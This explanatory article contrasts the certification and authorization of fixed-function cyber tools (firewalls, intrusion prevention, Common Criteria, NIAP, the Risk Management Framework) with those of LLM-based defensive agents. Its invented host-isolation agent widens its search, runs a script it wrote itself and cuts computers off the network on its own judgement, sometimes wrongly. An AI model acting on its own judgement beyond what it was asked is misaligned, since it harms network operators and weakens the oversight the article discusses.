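# Why certification methods for fixed-function cyber tools do not extend to open-ended agents

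## What are a fixed-function cyber tool and an open-ended agent?

A fixed-function cyber tool is a security product whose functions, interfaces and responses its makers specify in advance. The most familiar example is the firewall, which passes or refuses network traffic according to written rules. An open-ended agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that receives a goal and chooses its own sequence of actions to reach it. Both can defend a computer network. Military networks admit fixed-function tools through an established procedure in which a laboratory tests the product's stated functions, administrators fix its configuration, and a named official accepts the remaining risk. This procedure requires a list, written in advance, of what the product does, and nobody can write a complete one for an agent. Most of the public documents on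 the subject are American, and many come from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025).

Military cyber commands were already trying out such agents in 2026. US Army Cyber Command trained agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, then let them work under human oversight in the Army's part of the Defense Department network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army was also looking for agents that would read its network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026).

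### One alert, two systems

An intrusion detection system watches events on a network and analyzes them for signs of an attack. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an intrusion prevention system as one that does the same and can also try to stop any attack it finds. For example, an intrusion prevention system might be an appliance on the link between an office network and a server room, with all the traffic flowing through it. It stores signatures, which describe traffic typical of attacks, and a reaction for each signature.

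Suppose a workstation on the office side starts trying one port after another on a file server, a common way to find out which services will answer. The appliance extracts the header fields from each packet (the two addresses, the port numbers and a few flags) and counts how many ports the workstation has tried in the last minute. When the count passes a threshold that an administrator set, the port-scan signature matches. The appliance then looks up the reaction for that signature, drops the traffic, and records the signature's name, both addresses, the fields that matched and the action taken.

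An engineer could have described all of this before anyone switched the appliance on. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees product certification in the United States, lists the possible reactions in its requirements for such products, the *PP-Module for IPS* (2026). An appliance on a live link may pass the traffic, drop it, or alter the packets and send them on. It may also reset the connection, return a message that the destination is unreachable, or trigger another device to do the blocking. Radack adds that administrators usually choose which reaction goes with which type of alert. Some appliances can learn what normal traffic looks like by watching a network, and so write some of their own rules, but NIAP puts that ability outside the scope of its requirements.

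Now pass the appliance's record to a host-isolation agent ("host" is the trade's word for a computer on a network). This agent is an invented example, though security teams already use software with each of its powers. It can read alerts, query logs, run scripts on computers, edit firewall rules and cut a computer off from the network. Its instructions tell it to contain intrusions and keep essential services running. One plausible run goes like this:

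1. The agent reads the alert and queries the log store for recent logins on the workstation. It could as well have started with the file server.
2. The logs show an administrator's account logging in at 02:04 from a computer that the account had never used before. The agent searches for every other computer the account touched in the past week. Nobody told it to look back a week.
3. It writes a short script to list the programs running on the workstation, and runs it. The script did not exist until that moment.
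4. The output includes a program with an unfamiliar name. This could be an intruder's tool, or a scanner that the IT department installed on Monday. The agent treats it as an intruder's tool.
5. It cuts the workstation off from the network.
6. It finds the same program on a second computer, one that schedules fuel deliveries. Instead of isolating that computer it writes a firewall rule that lets it talk to the fuel depot and nothing else.
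7. It files a summary and stops.

The agent's five tools were listed before the run began, but the order of its calls, the one-week window, the text of the script, its reading of the unfamiliar program and the half-measure with the fuel computer were not. The agent might also take different steps in response to the same alert on another night. Ten calls to five tools allow 5<sup>10</sup> sequences, nearly ten million, even if every possible script is counted as the same script.

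The appliance can also do damage, since a badly chosen threshold will block legitimate traffic. But anyone could have predicted this kind of damage from the appliance's list of reactions. If the agent had completely isolated the fuel computer, the cause would have been its judgement about what that computer was for, which is not in any signature or setting.

Isolation is already an established function in security products. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) covers products that gather data from an organization's computers and let staff respond to what they find. These products must be able to quarantine either a computer or a malicious file, and to terminate a running program. NIAP assigns both functions to a role it calls the SOC analyst, meaning a person in a security operations centre. A laboratory can test that the quarantine command works, but the analyst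 decides whether to give it for the fuel computer at ten past two. Product certification could leave out that decision because a trained person made it, but when the agent takes over the analyst's role, software makes it.

### The parts of an agent

NIST (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", which equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion distinguishes an agent from a fixed-function tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) instead emphasizes the agent's reliance on a model to interpret and reason about its situation. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, released that guidance jointly with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

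The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot act on a network by itself. When its output contains a request in an agreed format, such as the names of the isolation tool and a computer, ordinary software around the model carries out the request. The instructions are standing text that the scaffolding supplies at the start of a run. They give the goal, the rules and perhaps some advice on the network's layout. Memory is the record of the run so far, plus any notes the scaffolding keeps from earlier runs. Because the model works from whatever text it receives, a note from last month can change what the agent does today, and two copies of the same agent with different notes may act differently.

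Tools are the functions that the scaffolding offers to the model, and they vary widely in the range of actions they allow. "Isolate a computer" takes a computer's name and does one thing. "Run a script" is also a single tool, but it accepts any program the model can write, so no one can list everything it might do.

An agent's behavior also depends on how its tools are described. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reports that the company's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on the program's current folder) after it moved out of its starting folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model. This complicates testing, because the wording and format of an agent's tools are part of what is being tested.

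Permissions are the rights of the accounts under which the tools run. An instruction never to isolate a server works only as long as the model follows it, but if the agent's account has no right to isolate servers, the network blocks the request whatever the model produces. This difference matters for certification because conventional software enforces permissions, and a laboratory can test that software in the conventional way.

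The loop joins these parts. A short program sends the model its instructions and memory, receives a tool request, runs the tool, adds the result to memory and sends everything back. It repeats this until the model signals that it has finished or a limit stops it. In its guide, Anthropic describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It mentions a maximum number of rounds as a common limit, and also pauses at which a person can step in. An inspector could read the loop's code in an afternoon and learn very little about what the agent will do with an alert, because that depends on the model and on what the tools return.

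### Between the two

The appliance and the agent are the ends of a range. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the path through models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Security teams write response procedures called playbooks, and a playbook with one model call is a workflow. Suppose a port-scan alert triggers a program that fetches the last day's logins and has a model label the activity hostile, harmless or unclear. The program isolates the workstation if the label is "hostile", unless the workstation is on a protected list, and alerts an analyst if the label is "unclear". The model may well choose the wrong label, but there are only three, and a laboratory can test the prewritten response to each.

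Anthropic describes more open-ended designs in which a central model chooses how to divide a task into subtasks, gives them to other models and combines their results. Anthropic still counts this as a workflow, although nobody can list the subtasks beforehand. The host-isolation agent is more open-ended than these designs.

Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to keep agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Much of the work of defending a military network is more predictable than that, and a playbook is enough. Tracking an intruder probably suits an agent, because where to look next depends on what the last search found. A playbook that covered every possible turn of an investigation would be hard to write and harder to keep current.

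### Testing, certifying and authorizing

These words often run together in conversation, but different people do the work and each activity ends in something different.

Testing means running a product and comparing what happens with what should happen. For example, a laboratory sends the appliance a packet whose source and destination addresses are identical (the "Land" attack, an old way to crash computers), captures the traffic, and checks that the configured reaction stopped the packet. The result describes that product in that set-up. The maker can run the same test before a laboratory sees the product.

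Certification is a finding, by a laboratory and a certifying body, that a product meets stated requirements. The appliance must meet NIAP's requirements, and the laboratory must hold both a national accreditation and NIAP's approval. The finding covers only those requirements. For example, NIAP says that judging how well a vendor's ready-made signatures work is not an objective of its requirements for intrusion prevention. Certification therefore shows that the appliance can inspect traffic and react as configured, but the appliance may still miss an attack because its signature for that attack is poor.

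Authorization is a decision about a system in a particular place. The authorizing official, a senior government officer, grants or refuses authority to operate and is accountable for the risk. The official can refuse even a certified product, because much of what makes the appliance safe or useful is outside the scope of the certificate. NIAP leaves each site to write the rules its appliance will enforce, and assumes that administrators have connected the appliance so that the relevant traffic cannot bypass it. Under a Defense Department requirement reproduced on cyber.trackr.live, the system must drop, block or redirect malicious traffic according to actions that the organization has defined in the site's security plan. The official therefore has to consider the appliance together with the site's rules and network.

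These people pass assurance evidence to one another. NIAP's requirements follow the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, and define assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. Assurance evidence supplies those grounds through test results, design descriptions, configuration guides and, for a system already running, its operating record. Few of the people who rely on this evidence saw it being produced. The certifying body relies on the laboratory's results. The authorizing official relies on the certificate and on assessments of the local installation, and the commander whose fuel deliveries depend on the network relies on the official. This works reasonably well for the appliance because a signature that matched a packet on the test bench will match the same packet on the live network, given the same configuration.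 The laboratory's results are therefore still useful to the official.

How much of this carries over to an agent is debatable. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement among public comments to NIST on agent security that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. For the host-isolation agent, tests of the isolation command, the account permissions and the log that records each action carry over unchanged. But an official deciding whether the agent may isolate computers at night without an analyst also needs evidence that it will pick the right computer, and the appliance's file contains none.

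## How is a fixed-function security product tested and certified?

Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems usually have a Common Criteria certificate before they are installed on US military networks. In July 2025, 35 nations belonged to the arrangement for recognizing one another's certificates, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), runs the American scheme. Federal policy requires departments and agencies to choose commercial products for national security systems from NIAP's Product Compliant List, so vendors need NIAP's certificate to sell products for those systems. National security systems include those that carry classified information or are used to command military forces.

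### From product to certificate

The vendor and the laboratory first agree on what will be tested. Common Criteria calls this the target of evaluation, a defined set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. For a physical firewall, the target is the whole device. For a virtual firewall, it is everything inside the virtual machine, including the operating system. The *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) excludes firewalls that run as ordinary applications on another party's operating system, because too much of what they depend on would lie outside the target. Vendors, government agencies, testing laboratories and academics write the profile's requirements together through the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC).

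A Protection Profile is a published set of security requirements for one class of product, together with the tests for them. Its security functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as record every administrator's login. Its security assurance requirements specify what evidence the evaluator must collect. The profile covers a whole class, such as firewalls or VPNs, so the vendor also needs a security target, which applies the profile to one product. The security target names the version, records the choices that the profile leaves open (such as which encryption protocols the product uses) and explains how the product meets each requirement.

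In the process the DoD Office of Inspector General describes, the vendor hires one of nine approved laboratories. Together they choose the profile and draft the security target. The laboratory then checks the product against the profile, searches public records for known vulnerabilities in it, and tests for those. It also writes instructions for users on setting up the product in the configuration it evaluated. NIAP's officials review the laboratory's report and supporting documents for accuracy and completeness. If they are satisfied, they issue the certificate and put the product on the list.

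### Why NIAP asks for exact conformance

Common Criteria also has assurance levels, up to level 7. Higher levels require closer scrutiny of how the vendor designed and built the product, and the highest involves formal mathematical methods. NATO's *Common Criteria*, a guidance page for people choosing products, recommends deciding what level is necessary before reading the product's security target and certification report. It contrasts this evaluation, in which the evaluator studies how the product is built, with penetration testing from the outside. Evaluation may take longer, but NATO considers the result more trustworthy.

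A level measures how closely the evaluators looked, but two firewalls can reach the same level with quite different functions under test, because each vendor writes its own security target. A buyer would have to read both targets to see what was tested. NIAP instead requires exact conformance to a profile. Under the Network Device profile, the security target must contain every mandatory requirement and any that the vendor's own choices trigger, so a vendor that selects a particular protocol takes on the tests for that protocol. The target may also include requirements from a published list of optional ones, but no others. Two firewalls certified under this profile have therefore passed the same core tests, regardless of vendor or laboratory. ND iTC (2025), the supporting document that sets out the evaluators' tests, gives the goal as "comparable, transparent and repeatable results".

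A vendor that invents a new protective function cannot have it evaluated until a technical community writes requirements for it, because ND iTC rules out the evaluation of any additional functionality. Evaluators also examine the design in less depth than they would at a high assurance level. Accepting these limits seems sensible for products that hundreds of offices buy, because most buyers cannot judge a security target that a vendor wrote to suit itself. Other countries can adopt the same profile. The Canadian Common Criteria Program (2026) endorsed version 4.0 of the Network Device profile in January 2026, six weeks after its release, and committed to certifying products against it.

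### One requirement, from threat to verdict

The Network Device profile covers the security that any router, switch, VPN gateway or firewall should have. One of its requirements concerns software updates, because an attacker who gets a firewall to install a tampered update controls its rules and logs from then on and can defeat every other protection on the device.

The requirement against this threat is FPT_TUD_EXT.1, "trusted update". An administrator must be able to find out which version is running and start an update, and the device must authenticate each update by its digital signature before installing it. To create the signature, the vendor runs the update file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value, and signs that value with a private key that only the vendor holds. The device hashes the file it receives and uses the vendor's public key to check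 that the signature matches the result.

The evaluator first checks the documents. The security target must describe every way of updating the device, how the device authenticates an update, and what it does when authentication succeeds or fails. The administrator's manual must agree with this description. The evaluator then tries some updates. The last row below comes from a neighboring requirement, which allows only administrators to update the device manually.

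| What the evaluator offers the device | Result needed to pass | Mistake the test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine update | The device installs it and reports the new version | The update mechanism does not work |
| A genuine update with some of its bytes altered | The device refuses it | The device never compares the signature with the file's contents |
| An update with no signature | The device refuses it | The device checks a signature only when it finds one |
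| An update with a well-formed signature from an unknown key | The device refuses it | The device trusts anybody's signature |
| A genuine update from someone who has not logged in as an administrator | The device refuses it | Anyone who can reach the device can change its software |

The evaluator also checks the version number before and after each attempt. If a device loads an update first and activates it later, perhaps at the next restart, the evaluator makes another check between loading and activation, when the new version should be present but not yet running. After refusing an update, the device must report the same version information as before. The evaluator repeats the genuine update and the three forgeries for every update method the device supports, so a device with manual updates, automatic checking and automatic installation goes through at least twelve attempts. If a product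 has several components, the evaluator repeats these attempts on each one.

If the evaluator cannot successfully complete every activity in the supporting document, the whole evaluation fails. A laboratory may change or omit an activity in rare cases, but the certifying body must agree and the report must record it.

Twelve attempts are good evidence, even if they include only one of the countless ways to alter a large update file, because the device puts every file through the same steps: it computes the hash, checks the signature, and installs or refuses the update. The evaluator knows these steps from the vendor's description and has no reason to expect the device to catch one altered byte and miss another.

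Evaluators test the cryptographic algorithms behind the steps separately. For ECDSA, a common digital signature algorithm, ND iTC prescribes 21 test cases for each supported combination of settings. The device must accept the three intact cases and reject the other eighteen, which contain six kinds of damage, such as a changed message or key. For a hash function, the evaluator gives the device random messages (512 for SHA-256 and 1,024 for its longer variants) and compares each result with that of an implementation known to be correct.

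Passing the trusted update test shows that the device can verify who made an update, but not that the update is any good.

### Known traffic and expected reactions

The Network Device profile leaves out intrusion prevention and assumes that something else protects the traffic passing through the device. NIAP covers intrusion prevention in a module, which supplements a base profile with its own threats, requirements and tests. The base profile covers threats to the device itself, and the module adds threats to the computers behind it, such as unauthorized access, leaks of sensitive information and floods of traffic that stop a service from working.

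The laboratory puts the appliance between a traffic generator, which can build custom packets and imitate attacks, and a packet sniffer, which records what comes out. NIAP accepts free software for the generator. For each header field on a long list, the evaluator writes a signature, assigns it a reaction, sends traffic that should trigger the signature, and checks the recording to confirm that the reaction took place.

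Some tests check that the rule being tested caused the appliance's response. The evaluator creates a signature, sends matching traffic and confirms that the appliance reacts. The evaluator then disables the signature and sends the same traffic again, which the appliance must let through. Without this second step, an appliance that blocked everything would pass. Tests for address lists are similar. The appliance must block traffic it would otherwise allow if the address is on the known-bad list, and allow traffic it would otherwise block if the address is on the known-good list. The evaluator then puts the same address on both lists and checks that the appliance follows its documented order of precedence.

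NIAP also names specific attacks, including overlapping packet fragments, oversized "ping" messages and packets with flags set to open and close a connection at once. The appliance must also detect patterns spread over many packets, such as floods and port scans, including the scan that began the previous section's example. Evaluators run the attacks one at a time to see which signature detected each, and repeat the tests on each type of network interface that can apply signatures.

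When the appliance searches packet contents for suspicious text, NIAP considers it neither required nor feasible to test all possible strings. Four bytes alone can take about 4.3 billion values. The evaluator must try at least one string for each listed kind of content, so a single file-transfer command can stand for more than thirty. The evaluator also repeats one of these tests with the text split across several packets, which is a simple way to evade weak inspection. Like the update tests, this sampling assumes that the appliance uses the same procedure to compare any string with its rules.

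The laboratory can also judge every result without knowing anything about the site where the appliance will be used. The evaluator configured how the appliance should react and can check the recording to see whether it did so.

Modules and base profiles are not always updated together. By mid-2026, the ND iTC listed only two modules for use with version 4.0 of the Network Device profile, one for firewalls and one for LiFi, which carries network traffic by light. Until it lists one for intrusion prevention systems, vendors of those systems presumably have to use an earlier version of the profile.

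### Cryptography, settings and approved lists

Among other checks beyond Common Criteria certification is validation under FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. Accredited laboratories test a module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate the results. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones add protection against physical tampering. A validated module also tests itself, for example by running a calculation with a known answer before real use. The Network Device profile does not require a device's own self-tests to comply formally with FIPS 140-3, but ND iTC wants them to give a comparable level of confidence.

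The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Defense Department's network, publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) on how to configure particular products and types of product. For each setting, a STIG gives a way to check it, a way to correct it and a severity rating. One setting might turn off an old protocol, and another might lock a console after some minutes without use. STIGs exist to prevent mistakes such as leaving the factory password on a certified firewall, which makes it an easy target.

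For years the department also kept its own register, the Department of Defense Information Network (DoDIN) Approved Products List, which DISA described as a single list of products that had completed both interoperability and cybersecurity certification. The list has since closed. DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) gave September 30, 2025 as the end date and cited duplicated processes and cost as the reasons. Products already in the queue could finish interoperability testing until the end of that year, and DISA planned to keep an archive available through fiscal year 2026, which has also ended. A vendor that still advertises a place on the list is therefore referring to an old test.

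The cybersecurity work moved to DISA's vendor STIG program, in which vendors help write the guides for their own products. Primary interoperability testing moved to industry, with revised requirements that the department planned to enforce through contracts from 2026. *Statement on VQ Conference Manager and DoDIN APL*, which the vendor VQ Communications wrote during the change, calls these requirements UCR-CORE and says a first draft was due at the end of January 2026. NIAP's list continues separately.

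NATO keeps a catalogue of approved security products and relies on Common Criteria certificates so that vendors don't need a new evaluation in each country. NATO warns that the online catalogue may be incomplete because of a backlog. NATO's explanation of mutual recognition is also out of date, since it lists 23 nations.

### What a certificate leaves out

A product can be validly certified without its main function being tested. Connect Secure, made by the American software company Ivanti, is a VPN, which lets staff reach an office network from outside through an encrypted tunnel. Ivanti chose to have it evaluated against the Network Device profile and not the VPN profile. NIAP's rules allowed this, so the laboratory never tested its VPN functions. This choice was unusual. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that more than 97 percent of the products listed as VPNs had been evaluated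 against a VPN profile as well as at least one other. But a buyer could discover the omission only by reading the evaluation documents, because NIAP's list did not clearly show which functions a laboratory had tested.

The laboratory searched for known vulnerabilities in Ivanti's product in early October 2023 and finished its reports in mid-December. On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that let attackers bypass the login and steal passwords, and by February 1 it had disclosed two more. The laboratory searched again on February 6 and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw, and it then replaced its earlier patches because attackers were still getting in. NIAP certified the product on February 23. Its officials told the inspectors that they had not known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches. In March,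 CISA disclosed that attackers had used the Ivanti flaws to compromise two of its systems.

NIAP now requires vendors to choose a profile that covers the product's core function. It has also agreed to search again for new flaws before it issues a certificate and to publish lists of tested and untested functions. These changes should prevent a repeat of the VPN omission, but they cannot keep a certificate current. When the inspectors pressed NIAP to remove the Ivanti products, it removed the versions it had certified in February 2024 but left two later versions on the list because they had separate certificates from June 2025. The Network Device profile also assumes that administrators will install updates regularly, so a site that does this will soon be using a version the laboratory never tested, unless the vendor has had the certificate extended.

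The certificate also does not cover the quality of the vendor's signatures, which NIAP does not ask evaluators to judge. The signatures often change daily, so a judgement about a months-old set would be of little use.

Later content can also do harm, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 showed. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. The program changes only with new releases, but CrowdStrike also frequently sends it content files that describe suspicious behavior to look for. One of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage affected hospitals, airlines and banks, among others.

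CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root cause analysis published the following month. In February 2024, a new release of the sensor had added a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code that fed data to these rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule without a wildcard in field 21. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's software for checking new content had approved the file because it was also written as if 21 values would be supplied.

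CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not start properly and had to be repaired by hand. A check of the kind in FPT_TUD_EXT.1 would not have helped, since the file did come from CrowdStrike. Even a careful laboratory might not have found the fault in the sensor that spring, when every rule of the new type was working as intended. The fault was already in the program, but it took a particular piece of data to trigger it. CrowdStrike responded by adding a check on the length of the list, testing a wider range of rules, and releasing new content to a few computers before the rest, which limits the damage from faults that testing misses.

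### Is there a profile for AI?

No Protection Profile for AI agents appears to exist as of October 2026. A company that sold the host-isolation agent as an agent therefore probably could not get it certified under the rule that NIAP adopted in February 2025, after the inspectors raised the Ivanti case. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, which the testing company atsec wrote for its customers, quotes NIAP's definition of core functionality as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". That product's primary purpose would be to decide how to respond to intrusions and to act on the decision, which no NIAP profile would cover.

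A company could also build the agent into a firewall and sell the product as a firewall. A laboratory could then certify the firewall and exclude the agent from the evaluation as additional functionality. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer might easily assume it covered the agent, much as buyers could have assumed Ivanti's certificate covered its VPN.

A technical community could try to write a profile for agents, but it would need a test and an agreed passing result for each requirement. These are much harder to define for the agent's choice of which computer to isolate than for its permissions or log, because the right choice depends on the network, the intruder and what the computer is doing at the time.

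## How does a military network grant authority to operate, and what does it ask of AI?

After a product is certified, the system that contains it still needs authority to operate (ATO), which covers the hardware and software, the people who use them and the mission they serve. The US government grants ATO through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a seven-step process developed by NIST. The Department of Defense instruction *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (DoDI 8510.01, 2022) sets out the military version. Military organizations may operate only systems with a current authorization, regardless of how they acquired them.

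### From preparation to monitoring

Suppose an air base wants to put the intrusion prevention appliance in front of the server that schedules fuel deliveries. In the first step, called "prepare", the parent organization appoints an authorizing official, who must be a government employee with expertise in the technology. The system's owner lists the information the system will handle and draws the authorization boundary, the line around the components that one ATO covers. The boundary might include the server, the appliance and the schedulers' workstations but exclude the fuel depot's network. The owner also plans how staff will monitor the system once it is running.

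The owner then categorizes the system by how much harm would follow if its information leaked, was altered, or became unavailable. A fuel schedule might need little secrecy but have to be available at all hours. The category determines the starting set of controls, which are the safeguards the system must have. Some controls are technical, such as encryption, and others are procedures, such as closing the accounts of people who leave.

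NIST's catalog contains more than 1,000 controls. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred of them, as Carroll explains in *Outpaced* (2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the select step, the owner chooses the controls and records them in a security plan, along with any departure from the standard set. The system can inherit some controls from its surroundings, such as the base's guards and locked doors. A shared computing platform can supply more than 80 percent of the controls for software designed to run on it.

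Implementing the controls produces evidence, called artifacts. Administrators configure the appliance according to its STIG and keep the scan results that show each setting. They also record who may change a signature and how. In the assess step, an assessor reads these documents, interviews the staff and checks that the system matches them, perhaps by trying to log in to the appliance with a closed account. The assessor then reports which controls work and which do not. Contractors may do this work, but only a government official may accept the risk and authorize the system.

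Monitoring then continues for as long as the system runs. Staff scan for new vulnerabilities, review the controls at least once a year and record changes to the system. After a significant change, such as a connection to another network, the official may have to review the system again.

### What the official signs

The official receives an authorization package, which contains the security plan, the assessor's report, and a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). The POA&M lists each known weakness, how the owner will fix it, and by when. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk under set terms until a set date. An ATO can last up to three years, but Carroll notes that officials often grant shorter ones. Carroll's example is a program that has funding for only one year and may not be able to pay for security after that.

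If the assessor finds that the appliance cannot yet send its logs to the base's security operations centre, the official could refuse authorization until it can, or grant an ATO with conditions. The conditions might be that an administrator copies the logs by hand every evening and that the connection is working within ninety days. A conditional ATO is sensible if fuel trucks are waiting, but it depends on someone checking after ninety days that the connection works.

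Checking controls one at a time can miss weaknesses in how they combine, so the department also has people attack the whole system. Its test policy, DoDI 5000.89, provides for two kinds of exercise. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the system's administrators to find as many ways in as they can. In an adversarial assessment, a red team imitates an enemy while the usual defenders try to keep the mission going. A red team might discover that a password saved on a scheduler's workstation also opens the appliance, even though each had passed its own checks. DoDI 8510.01 requires military organizations to give the results of cybersecurity tests to the authorizing official.

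### Reusing an authorization and keeping it current

Reciprocity means that one official accepts another's assessment instead of ordering a new one. If an Army base wanted the same fuel system, its official could read the Air Force package and review only the differences. Department of Defense leaders want more of this. The deputy secretary's 2024 memo, *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues*, describes reciprocity as critical to delivering capabilities faster, along with keeping up security standards.

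Carroll found that reciprocity often fails in practice. Officials cannot search one another's packages and may not know a reusable one exists. When they find one, they need the original official's permission to open it, and it may be in a different format or leave out controls they consider important. They also gain little by accepting someone else's assessment. Program offices therefore frequently start a new package and upload the old documents by hand.

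Continuous authorization addresses a different difficulty, the speed at which software changes. In 2018, an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained an authorization that covered its process for building and testing software. Its developers could then release each update that passed the tests without a new decision. The department's general criteria for this, published in 2024, require continuous monitoring of a system's controls, active cyber defense, and DevSecOps, a development method that builds security checks into the production of each release. Carroll points out that continuous authorization speeds up updates for systems that already have an ATO but does not make the first ATO easier to get.

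### The case against the process

Carroll mainly criticizes the process for being slow, varying from one official to the next, and assessing a system at a single moment. One cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its projects across several federal organizations since 2016 and found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to document portals. Unclear or inaccessible expectations from the authorizing official were one reported cause of delay in the projects that took longer than a year.

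The survey covers one firm's work, and 36 months was its longest case. Carroll looked for government figures on how long an ATO takes and found none for the whole process or any of its steps. People also measure from different starting points. A program manager might count from contract award, and an official from the arrival of a complete package. It is therefore impossible to give a typical duration, but Carroll's account of how the time is spent is more convincing because it draws on people at several stages of the process.

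According to that account, much of the delay comes before an assessor sees anything. Carroll imagines a program manager who wants to supply AI-enabled drones to the Air Force, the Army and the Navy but has no directory showing which official is responsible for what. The Air Force department alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials for different mission areas, and their paperwork requirements vary. At least one real program faced a backlog of more than a year. Some programs look for an official who has time for them or is reputed to ask for less, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping".

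The quality of assessments also varies. Some officials have given authorization over the telephone, while others send people to audit the physical system. Assessors routinely ask owners of cloud systems for physical hardware documents that do not apply to a cloud. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so a package that looks complete and familiar is easier to get approved, regardless of how secure the system is. Carroll expects AI to make this worse, because judging a model's training data or the limits of its decisions takes skills largely unrelated to completing an RMF package.

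An ATO also covers a system that may soon change, since every patch alters it slightly. The rules do not precisely define which changes are significant enough to need another review. A program manager with an urgent fix can install it and hope the official agrees it was minor, or wait months for an answer. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's belief about one case, but it explains why some officers consider the delay dangerous.

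### The case for it

The military keeps authorizing officials separate from the people who buy systems so that cost and schedule do not override security. Program managers have good reasons to want a system in service quickly, and the official's job is to refuse it if it is not safe enough. Carroll wants a much faster process but still rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, to skip the compliance work before authorization. If a system that nobody assessed leaks sensitive data, fining the contractor will not recover the data.

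Two officials can also reach different decisions about the same product and both be right. An appliance that lets all traffic through when it fails might suit the fuel server, which has to keep running, but not a network that holds the names of informants. Some of the inconsistency that frustrates vendors comes from officials considering each network's mission, which a single approval for every site would not take into account.

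Requirements that programs cannot find out in advance are harder to defend. Carroll proposes that federal organizations publish their critical controls and each official's areas of responsibility. Officials could still refuse a system under this proposal. Congress has also put pressure on officials through Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide timelines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal delayed authorizations.

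### Has the 2025 construct replaced it?

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would replace the RMF, which the department criticized for relying on "static checklists and manual processes". The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operate) and ten principles, including automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and reciprocity. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, an official at Navy Installations Command thought the biggest hurdle would be getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

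The construct does not appear to have replaced DoDI 8510.01 yet. In July 2026, the Department of War still listed the instruction in its online policy library, with only "DoD" changed to "DoW" in the name. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, listed no replacement up to August 3, 2026, but did list a new manual on cyber testing during development, published in February 2026. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said at the 2026 TechNet Cyber conference that the overhaul of the RMF and the ATO process was in progress.

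Carroll considers the construct the broadest reform so far but judged in August 2026 that it was too early to tell whether it works. The construct seems likely to help cloud software that fits an existing shared platform more than it helps drones or other equipment in the field. Anyone who applied to authorize an AI agent in autumn 2026 would therefore probably still have gone through the RMF's steps.

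### Authorizing the server and assessing the model

The rules for AI keep those steps and add to them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (July 14, 2025) applies to any AI system that any part of the department uses. It divides each system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the server or cloud service that hosts the model, along with its access controls and security monitoring. This layer goes through the RMF and needs an ATO.

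The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only and does not need its own authority to operate (ATO). The department uses this process for technology that will become part of a larger system. The evidence includes a software bill of materials (a list of the software's components), code review, vulnerability scans, test results and information about who made the model and how they trained it. Integrity checks look for signs that someone has altered the model or its software. The team adds all of this to the package for the infrastructure, an assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides.

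Much of this evidence, like the signature test on a firewall update, can show who made the model and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the model works well. The department addresses that question in the Responsible AI Toolkit from its Chief Digital and AI Office. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance, but these metrics should inform risk decisions". An official should therefore consider the model's test results, but someone else decides what performance to expect. The department also acknowledges that it has no single answer to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough.

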